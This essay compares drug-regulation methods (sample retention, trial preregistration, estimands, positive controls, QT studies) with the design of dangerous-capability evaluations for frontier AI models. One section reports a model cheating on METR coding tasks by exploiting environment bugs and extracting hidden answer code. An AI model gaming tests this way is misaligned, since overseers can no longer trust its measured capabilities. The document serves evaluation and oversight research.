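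In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper isn't policy. It could be years before it leads to any, since a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices came years before the main guidance (Covington, 2026). The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

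Many new devices run on a general model from another company, which may update it without the device maker's involvement. The stroke program doesn't have this problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is asking in the discussion paper how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates. The agency is considering controls ranging from a note in the device maker's own records to FDA authorization before the change, with predetermined plans as one option.

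The FDA is also considering letting the general model's developer send it a confidential file that device makers could refer to in their applications. The file might include a commitment to give notice of updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, had earlier suggested rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would also be a cheap check for AI developers' customers, although it would only detect changes in the skills the test measures.

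Another idea in the discussion paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The trade looks worse for dangerous capabilities than for most medical devices, because one successful attack could do enormous harm before anyone noticed a problem.

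Advance plans could still work for some changes to general AI models. A developer could agree to retrain its model on customer-service conversations every month and release each version if tests of dangerous abilities show no increase. A plan for a large training run would be much harder to write. The maker of the stroke program knows what it wants to improve and can measure it. But a developer who trains a model on science and programming wants it to get better at many things, and can't list every dangerous skill that might improve too.

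Repeated testing is also a problem because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues warn, a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once a team uses the results to guide revisions. If a developer adjusts and retests its model after every failed danger test, the model may eventually pass because the adjustments suit those particular questions. An outside checker should therefore hold back some questions for the final decision.

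### The European rules on updates

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) already covers updates to general models. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must write a report explaining why its model's most serious risks are acceptable, and update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds. The code's examples of changes that could invalidate the explanation include further training, new tools and more computing time per answer.

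If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model in the EU. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The code covers most of the changes that matter, but it sorts them into fewer levels than the drug rule does. Its requirements depend mainly on whether a change is material, which the developer judges first. If the developer decides a change is not material, regulators may hear nothing until the next six-month update, while a drug company that makes a moderate change must give the FDA details before selling the resulting product.

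The code also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without saying what that means for an update. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching access to the size of the change. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to send the model questions and read its answers. For a large jump in capability, they might also need some access to its internal workings, and for a still larger one, full access to the weights and the ability to retrain the model. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluators have measured it.

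### Sorting five changes to one model

Suppose a developer has tested an imaginary model called Heron, both with and without its filters, and gave it up to an hour for each task. The developer then plans five changes. A regulator could adapt the drug rule to sort them as follows:

| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same weights and settings on new servers, after checking that sample answers match | Record only | This is like replacing a machine with one of the same design |
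| Add a stricter filter for biology questions | Notify on the day | The filter should only make misuse harder, so waiting has no benefit |
| Turn off the filter for vetted laboratories | Notify 30 days ahead | Testers have already measured Heron without the filter, but more people will now have access to that version |
| Let Heron work for ten hours on each task | Retest in part | Extra time could help with hacking or planning an experiment, but probably not with short factual questions |
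| Train Heron further on a large amount of science and programming | Retest in full | Any skill could improve, including ones the developer wasn't trying to teach |

The right class depends on the existing evidence as well as on the change. If the developer had tested Heron only with its filter on, turning the filter off would require a full retest. The developer should choose the class before it sees any new results, and use the stricter class when it is unsure. As in the drug rule, the regulator could object during the 30 days.

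Partial retests need a clear rule for when to do a full retest. Suppose the original Heron succeeded at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. The developer runs 100 attempts after each update and must do a full retest if at least 10 succeed. If Heron's real success rate is still 5%, the chance of an unnecessary full retest is only about 3%. If the rate has risen to 15%, the chance of catching the increase is about 94%. But if it has doubled to 10%, that chance is only about 55%, so the developer would need more attempts to detect a change of that size reliably.

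Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each raise the success rate by one percentage point, Heron goes from 5% to 15%. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one would have to detect a one-point rise each time, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 attempts. It should compare every version with the last fully tested one.

This system would add work, especially for developers that change their system prompts every few days. A plan that the regulator approves once could cover most of those changes, much as a drug company can agree on a protocol for routine manufacturing changes. The main difficulty is deciding which changes are routine. Drug regulators can use decades of chemistry to predict what a new filler will do, but AI researchers often can't predict the effect of a new prompt without trying it. Developers would have to learn this by recording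 what their changes did, and regulators should expect some mistakes under the first version of the rules.

### A stored model in place of a stored pill

A developer can keep a sample of an AI model by saving the checkpoint it tested. It also needs to save the full test configuration, including the system prompt, tools, scaffold, filters, time limits and scoring rules. Without these, another tester might run the same weights and get a very different result.

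To make later changes detectable, the developer can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the files. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and with a well-designed method it is impractical to make another file with the same one. The process could work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer saves the checkpoint and configuration and sends their hashes to an outside checker, who records the date.
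2. The testers attach the hashes to their results.
3. At release, the developer calculates the hashes of the files it is putting into service, and the checker compares them with the originals.
4. The developer keeps the saved files for several years, so that the checker can ask to repeat a test.

A model's files are cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Unlike a pill, the model doesn't deteriorate. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators need lasting access to the same version to repeat earlier tests, even after a newer model has replaced it.

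The FDA doesn't trust drug companies to keep the samples from an outside laboratory's study, but AI developers would resist handing over their most valuable files. The hash makes handing them over less necessary. If a developer kept the checkpoint and later swapped it, as the Par executive swapped the tablets, the new file wouldn't match the checker's hash. The developer could still delete the checkpoint, so the regulator should treat a missing file as a failure to support the test result. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer should encrypt the files and keep them offline.

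A hash can't prove the testers used the file it came from. External evaluators often send questions to a model on the developer's servers and see only the answers. A dishonest developer could give them a weaker model and record the hash of the real one, much as Vitarine supplied the wrong drug in its own capsules. The checker could watch the developer load the model, or later run the stored checkpoint on the same questions and compare the scores. If the original test used live web search, changes to the web might explain some of the difference in scores, so the testers should save the pages the model read.

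A hash also can't show how much two versions differ. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's abilities. If the hashes don't match at release, the developer should therefore classify the change and retest if necessary. Even if they do match, the original test may have been inadequate, for example because of poor elicitation.

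The stored checkpoint is least useful once other people can change the weights, because it is evidence only of what the developer released. People who modify an open-weight model have no reason to tell the original developer what they did. Carpenter and Ezell count this among the ways a regulator could lack information, since the regulator might know all about the original model and never see the modified one.

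Customers who use a model through the developer's servers can also build their own tools and scaffolds, although the developer can limit what they do. For medical devices, the FDA's discussion paper proposes testing the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted by Innolitics). That makes sense when one company sells one product for one purpose. But for dangerous capabilities, testers need to consider the strongest version that an attacker could reasonably build.

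Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer has to retrain it to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous skills, then test the retrained model, because the developer can't require people who modify the model later to report their changes. Attackers may later find better training methods or tools, so the test results would need a date and a description of what the testers tried.

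## Setting the test plan and the deciding measure in advance

Even when a company tests the right product, it can choose which outcome counts after seeing the results. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 22%, and a company that didn't name the deciding outcome in advance can report that one as its finding. An AI developer has the same freedom, though it usually wants a low score. It can test a model with ten different prompts and present the lowest-scoring one as its normal method.

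Drug regulators limit this freedom by getting companies to commit to a plan before they have any results.

### How a drug company commits to a plan

Researchers make the commitment public by registering the trial. A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website that opened in 2000. Researchers enter each trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules, locations and the outcomes they will measure (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). Leading medical journals later began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to report results as well.

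The company also names a primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. It has to specify when that outcome will be measured, because a pill could work well at week six and wear off by week twelve. The company can measure other outcomes too, but a good result on one of those generally can't make up for missing the primary endpoint.

The company's statisticians then write a statistical analysis plan, which specifies how they will calculate the difference between the groups, which patients they will include and how they will handle missing readings. They finish the plan before anyone learns which patients took the drug. They also say whether they will look at the results before the trial ends, because early looks give a useless drug extra chances to pass. If a company checks its data five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the result passes the usual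 5% test, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

A company that wants more certainty can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment. It submits the protocol for a planned trial, and the agency has 45 days to say whether the design could support approval. Once they agree in writing, the FDA can back out only for limited reasons, mainly the discovery of a substantial scientific problem after the trial has begun. In 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement for a trial of Vascepa, a fish-oil drug made by Amarin. The drug had succeeded in lowering patients' triglycerides, a type of blood fat, but large trials of other drugs had by then cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks.

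### Trials as filed and trials as published

Antidepressant research shows what can happen when readers don't have a trial's plan. The FDA sees all of a company's studies, so its files include trials that never reached a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the published versions of those trials.

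The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals, according to a summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that suggested the drug had worked. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

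The FDA could tell when a company had switched outcomes because it knew which outcome the company had chosen in advance. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials, identifies ten negative trials that were published as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones. Nobody could have detected this without the FDA's files. People who read an AI developer's system card, like the doctors who read the journals, cannot tell whether the reported outcomes are the ones chosen in advance.

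Reporting has improved since. In an update to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. The new rules on registration and reporting probably helped, but the study covers few trials and only one type of drug.

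Kaplan and Irvin found a larger change in large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so the researchers might have reported a success if they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results.

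Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. They found little support for some other explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. But ordinary heart care was improving, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had taken a larger part in running the trials. Also, according to the study's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials started before the registry opened in 2000. Registration can't have committed researchers to an outcome when those trials began, although it could have stopped them from switching outcomes later.

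A direct comparison of registered and unregistered trials supports the same conclusion. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). Researchers who don't register may be less careful in other ways, though, so this doesn't prove that registration caused the difference either.

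Registration does little good if nobody compares the plan with the published report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. It accepted any change of outcome that was openly declared. The trials still reported only 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones correctly, and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials that needed a correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke.

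Researchers can also edit a registry entry after a trial has started or even finished, and *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that a significant proportion of trials change their primary outcomes this way. The registry keeps the old versions, so a checker can find the change. Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, which is very little work compared with running one. An AI regulator could do the same kind of check, but it would have to assign someone to do it.

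### The patient who takes a second drug

A company that keeps its primary endpoint still has choices to make, because patients don't always follow the plan. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is still dangerously high in week four, so the doctor adds a second drug, known as a rescue drug. By week twelve the patient's pressure has fallen by 12 points. The company has to decide whether to count that as a success for its pill.

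In 2019 drug regulators and companies agreed on an international guideline for such cases, called ICH E9(R1). Under the guideline, a company defines its estimand (the treatment effect it wants to estimate) before the trial. To do this, it specifies the treatments, patients and outcome, how it will summarize the difference between groups, and how it will handle events such as a patient taking a rescue drug.

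The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose 10% of patients on the pill and 40% of those on the placebo need the rescue drug. With it, their pressure falls by 12 points, and without it, the fall would have been 2 points. Among the other patients, pressure falls by 10 points on the pill and 4 on the placebo. The company could handle the rescue drug in several ways:

- It could use everyone's actual readings. The average fall is 10.2 points with the pill and 7.2 with the placebo, so the pill's benefit is 3 points.
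- It could estimate what would have happened without the rescue drug. The averages are then 9.2 and 3.2, and the benefit is 6 points.
- It could count anyone who needed the rescue drug as a failure. By that measure, 90% of patients succeed on the pill and 60% on the placebo.

These are all legitimate answers to different questions. A health service might want to know how patients will do in practice, when doctors can add other drugs, while a pharmacologist might want to know what the pill does by itself. But if the company chooses the question after seeing the data, it can pick the one whose answer makes its drug look best.

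### One AI test with three results

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

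GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs with cheating.

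Imagine a rule under which a developer must add safeguards or stop if a model's time horizon is more than 50 hours:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above the imaginary 50-hour threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but very uncertain |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

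The model and its answers are the same in every row, so a developer that could choose the treatment afterwards could choose whether its model crossed the threshold.

METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, so it had a rule in advance. If it had applied the rule mechanically, it would have reported 11.3 hours, and the whole confidence interval would have fallen below 50 hours. Instead, METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

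METR's experience suggests that a plan also needs a rule for when the measurement is unreliable. For instance, a developer could commit to calling a result inconclusive if reasonable ways of scoring cheating put the model on different sides of the threshold. The developer would then have to treat the model as dangerous until a better test showed otherwise.

How to score a run in which the model steals the answer depends on what the test is for. If the test is for whether a model can write a complicated program, the run isn't a success, but it also isn't good evidence of inability, because the model may have been able to write the program honestly. If the test is for whether the model can hack, stealing the answer may itself be evidence that it can.

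An AI tester can fix the bug, run the same model again and observe the result directly, whereas a statistician in a drug trial can only estimate what a patient's blood pressure would have been without the rescue drug. Fixing and rerunning takes work, and the model may find another loophole. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce the problem.

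Besides cheating, a test plan has to cover refusals, runs that hit the time limit, crashes in the software around the model, and signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. Counting a refusal as a failure would understate what the model can do for an attacker who knows how to get past refusals. Leaving out every run that hits the time limit could overstate its capability, since those runs are probably the hardest ones.

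### Fixing a plan for a search

The main objection to fixing a test plan in advance is that elicitation takes trial and error, because nobody knows at the start which prompt or scaffold will elicit the most capability from a new model. A good engineer reads the model's failed attempts, notices that it keeps misusing a tool, rewrites the instructions and tries again. If the plan forbade this, the developer would get a weak test and a misleading null result, and could use the plan to excuse both.

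Drug companies also have to search, and they do much of it before the pivotal trial. In phase 2 they try different doses and types of patient, and use what they learn to write the phase 3 protocol. AI testers can likewise change their methods freely while they look for the best one, then commit to that method and measure the model on tasks they haven't used.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar recommendation to outside evaluators who run automatically scored tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The document calls preregistration best practice and describes it as reviewing and approving the experiments before work on the model starts. It also accepts that elicitation proceeds by trial and error, and asks testers to record each change, the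 reason for it and its effect on the results.

The network suggests dividing the test questions into separate sets. Testers use a handful of questions to get a feel for the model, then 70 to 80% to refine their methods, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final measurement. The network describes these percentages as only a rule of thumb. If testers refined their methods on the same questions they used for the final measurement, they might find a prompt that suits those particular questions and overestimate the model. However, a test with 40 questions would leave only about 8 to 12 for the final measurement, which is very few to support a null result.

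In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, the more worrying mistake is to stop searching too early. An AI developer may stop improving its test methods while the model still looks safe, much as a drug company that keeps checking its data may stop a trial when the drug looks good. The plan should therefore specify how hard the testers have to try and when they can stop, but leave them free to choose their methods.

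For the imaginary model Heron, a plan for a hacking test might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Treat Heron as capable unless the final results rule out a success rate above 10% |
| Minimum effort | Four engineers work for three weeks, using a version without safeguards and a scaffold at least as good as the one for the company's coding tests |
| Stopping rule | After the three weeks, stop only when five serious changes in a row have failed to improve the score on the practice tasks |
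| Scoring | Success means gaining control of the target computer; if Heron cheats, fix the loophole and run the task again |
| Left open | Prompts, tools, further training and anything else the engineers want to try, as long as they record it |

The numbers in this plan are only examples. A developer could meet some of them without trying hard, for instance by assigning four inexperienced engineers or making five changes it expects to fail. The record of changes would help an outside checker notice this. A regulator could also raise the minimum effort as it learned how long it usually takes to find a model's best performance.

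The plan can also include some changes of method. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), Michelle Vaccaro proposes a staged plan in which researchers say in advance how they will respond to the results of a pilot test. For example, they might give the model more context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, or switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. They label anything unplanned as exploratory.

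### Why unplanned evidence of danger should count

In most sciences, researchers treat an exploratory finding as tentative until another study confirms it. For dangerous capabilities, the treatment should depend on whether the finding suggests that a model has the capability or lacks it.

Suppose an engineer has finished the planned tests of Heron and tries one more scaffold out of curiosity. With that scaffold, Heron breaks into the target computer. The break-in still counts as evidence of what Heron can do, even though the test was unplanned and 20 earlier scaffolds failed, because attackers can also try many methods and keep the one that works.

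Now suppose Heron exceeds the 10% threshold in the planned test but fails every task when the engineer tries another scaffold. The developer learns almost nothing about safety from those failures. A capable model can fail for many reasons, such as confusing instructions or a broken tool, and an attacker won't choose a setup that makes it fail.

The FDA similarly treats unplanned findings of harm differently from unplanned findings of benefit. If several patients in a trial develop liver failure, the agency will investigate even if nobody listed liver failure as an endpoint. But if a drug fails overall but seems to help one small group of patients, the agency will usually want a new trial before it accepts that the benefit is real.

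An exploratory finding of danger can still be wrong, especially if it is a percentage and not a single clear success. Suppose Heron's real success rate is 5% with every prompt, and an engineer tries 20 prompts ten times each. There is about an 83% chance that at least one prompt will succeed two or more times, giving a measured rate of at least 20%. The developer should therefore add safeguards provisionally, then retest the best prompt on new tasks. It can remove the safeguards if the high score disappears.

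Treating planned and unplanned findings differently gives developers a reason not to explore, since an unplanned finding can only count against them. The minimum effort and the stopping rule are partly meant to counter this. Outside evaluators can also explore, and they have less to lose from a bad result.

### When another experiment costs a dollar

Some researchers think preregistration makes little sense for AI. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that its benefit is hard to see when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again.

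Vaccaro argues that the low cost of AI experiments makes preregistration more necessary. A drug company that pays tens of millions of dollars for a pivotal trial can't run 20 of them and publish the best. An AI researcher can run 20 versions of an experiment in an afternoon, and the published paper may not mention the other 19. The antidepressant companies left 23 trials unpublished even though trials are expensive, so AI developers probably leave out some cheap experiments too.

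Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has just seen to influence their next estimate, and showed how much the result can depend on the version of the experiment. She varied the model, the prompt, the questions and other details to produce 2,430 versions. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the opposite effect. A researcher could have selected three models that agreed with one another and presented their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

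Vaccaro's paper is about experiments on how AI agents behave, but the same problem affects tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer could run the test with many prompts and report only a low score. She suggests that researchers commit in advance to a set of versions and a way of combining the results. When testing for a dangerous capability, the developer could commit to reporting every version and basing its decision on the highest score, after checking that score on new tasks.

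Publishing the code only lets other people repeat the version the researcher chose, so it doesn't solve the problem. Outsiders would still have to find the alternatives themselves, with less time and possibly no access to the model. Researchers can also get around preregistration by exploring first and registering the winning version afterwards, so Vaccaro would require them to disclose their pilot tests. They could lie, but the raw records of the runs would make a lie easier to catch.

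Preregistration is still unusual in AI research. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) notes that AI conferences and journals don't require it. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried it in 2020 and 2021 but attracted few papers.

### What would have changed the developer's mind

A developer can make its conclusions easier to check by saying which results would have changed them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes this among its criteria. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organizations. To meet the minimum, a developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this in advance, either publicly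 or with a credible outside body.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer. Their imaginary developer tells the British and American governments' AI institutes before testing that it will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of these things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological tests.
- It raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
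- Attackers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal testers find a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

A reader can disagree with these numbers, but can also see whether the developer followed its own rule.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. None of the three reports even partially met this criterion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher risk level. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally but didn't share them in full.

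Reed and colleagues are sympathetic to developers that prefer to weigh all the evidence together, since nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves and a rigid formula could force a developer to ignore something important. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and remain free to revise it. This is a modest request, because a developer that revised the set would only have to explain why, as drug researchers do when they openly declare a change of outcome measure.

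Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 2026 system cards meet the criterion, and the available evidence is indirect. For example, Anthropic had no formula for turning Mythos 5.1's test scores into a verdict on CB-2. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research, but urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

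Reports also often omit more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the model and test combinations it examined, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most of these tests don't measure dangerous capabilities, but if a report doesn't describe how a test was run, nobody can compare it with the developer's plan.

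### Agreeing on a plan without delaying each model

An AI regulator could copy the special protocol assessment and approve a developer's plan before testing begins. A 45-day review for every model would be slow for a company that released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks after publishing the system card for 5.1. But most of a plan for a hacking test doesn't depend on the model, so the regulator could approve one plan for each dangerous capability and let the developer reuse it for several successive models.

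The agreement would need an exception like the one the FDA used for Vascepa. If researchers discovered a much better way to elicit hacking ability, or models learned to cheat on the agreed tasks, the regulator should be able to reopen the plan at once. Developers would have less certainty than drug companies do, because AI methods change faster than medical ones.

Developers may also have good reasons to keep parts of a plan secret. Detailed test questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and a future model could learn the questions from a public document during training. The developer could give the full plan to the regulator and publish only the decision rule, the minimum effort and a hash of the complete file. Anyone allowed to see the plan later could use the hash to check that the developer hadn't rewritten it after the results came in.

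## Showing that a test could have found a dangerous capability

A developer can test the right model, follow its plan exactly and still miss a dangerous capability because the test is too weak. Drug regulators face the same problem whenever a company wants to show that a drug doesn't have a harmful effect, such as disturbing the heartbeat, so they ask for proof that the study could have detected the effect.

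### Trials that succeed by finding no difference

According to the international guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001), a trial that finds a difference between two treatments has shown that it can detect a real one, an ability called assay sensitivity. A trial that finds no difference usually hasn't shown this, because two drugs look alike whether both work or neither does.

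Many patients with depression improve on a placebo, so effective antidepressants often fail to beat one even in well-run trials. A company therefore can't prove that a new antidepressant works by showing that it does about as well as an old one. The comparison is more informative for many infections, where far more patients recover with an effective drug than without one.

The guideline lets a company argue for assay sensitivity from history if it can show that earlier trials of the same design regularly detected the established drug's effect and that it ran the new trial equally well. If the established drug cures far fewer patients than usual, something has probably gone wrong in the new trial. A company can also add a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, that shows directly that the trial can detect a working drug.

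Results from earlier tests are weaker evidence for AI than for drugs, because last year's AI tests used different models and scaffolds. AI developers need to prove directly, within the same study, that their test could have found a dangerous capability. Drug companies have a well-developed method for providing this kind of proof.

### The heart-rhythm study

The QT interval, measured on a heart tracing (ECG), is the time from the start of the electrical signal in the heart's main chambers to the end of their recovery. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to torsade de pointes, a rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Several drugs have left the market for this reason. The disorder is too rare to count in an ordinary trial, so companies measure the QT interval as a warning sign.

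The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) describes a dedicated trial, usually in healthy volunteers, to measure whether a drug lengthens the heart's QT interval. Drugs that lengthen it by about 5 milliseconds or less don't appear to cause the heart rhythm disorder torsade de pointes. A new drug passes if the 95% upper bound on its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds, which gives reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5.

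A study could also find a small effect because researchers took the tracings at the wrong time or read them badly. To rule this out, they give some volunteers a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to lengthen the interval. Suppose two studies get the same result for a new drug:

| | New drug's effect (upper bound) | Positive control's effect (lower bound) | Conclusion |
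|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 3 ms (7 ms) | 9 ms (6 ms) | The new drug passes |
| Study B | 3 ms (7 ms) | 2 ms (−1 ms) | The study can't clear the drug |

Study B failed to detect a drug that everyone knows has an effect, so it might have missed the new drug's effect too.

The FDA's question-and-answer document *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (revised October 2026) sets two conditions for the control. The study must detect a clear increase in the interval with the control drug, and must show that it could detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A control drug that lengthens the interval by 30 milliseconds would meet the first condition but might not meet the second, because even a crude study can detect a large effect. To meet the second condition, the company could look at the hours when the control's effect is weaker.

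Companies also test the new drug at higher doses than patients will take, if that is safe. Under the 2026 revision, a company doesn't need a separate positive control if it has good data at a high enough exposure, commonly twice the highest level patients are likely to reach.

### The rule of three

Even a sensitive study can miss a rare event. The rule of three is a quick way to work out how rare. Suppose an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

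- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If no events occur in 300 trials, the upper bound on the event rate is about 1%. With 3,000 trials, it is about 0.1%.

These are also the usual sizes of phase 3 drug trials, but often only half of the patients take the new drug. If 1,500 people take it and none has a certain side effect, the side effect could still affect one patient in 500.

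An AI developer can easily run 3,000 trials if each is a short question, but not if each is a ten-hour hacking task. The same upper bound is also less reassuring for AI, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts, testers have a 22% chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one.

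### Why a better test beats a longer one

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how much a clean result should change a checker's mind. The ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

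Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to one in 2,000. A developer tries 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public test AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. The chance of this is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 0.59, for the unsafe model and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or about 0.77, for the safe one. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so a checker who initially put the chance that the model was unsafe at 50% should still put it at about 44%.

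The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the unsafe model's rate is one in 100 and the safe model's is again half that, the ratio is 0.07, and the checker's estimate should fall from 50% to about 7%. Kaur gives these figures for other rates:

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of danger tenfold |
|---|---|---|
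| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

If a developer can feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts, a test of this kind can't provide strong evidence about the rarest harms in the table. Kaur therefore recommends improving the test.

Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful result from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.90, or about 0.11. One failed attempt is then as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate.

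The team's success rate against safe models also matters. If the team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, the ratio after one failure is 0.10 divided by 0.15, or 0.67, and even five independent failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the better team. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this could happen if the scorers gave credit for textbook facts that almost any model can state. These success rates are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its own.

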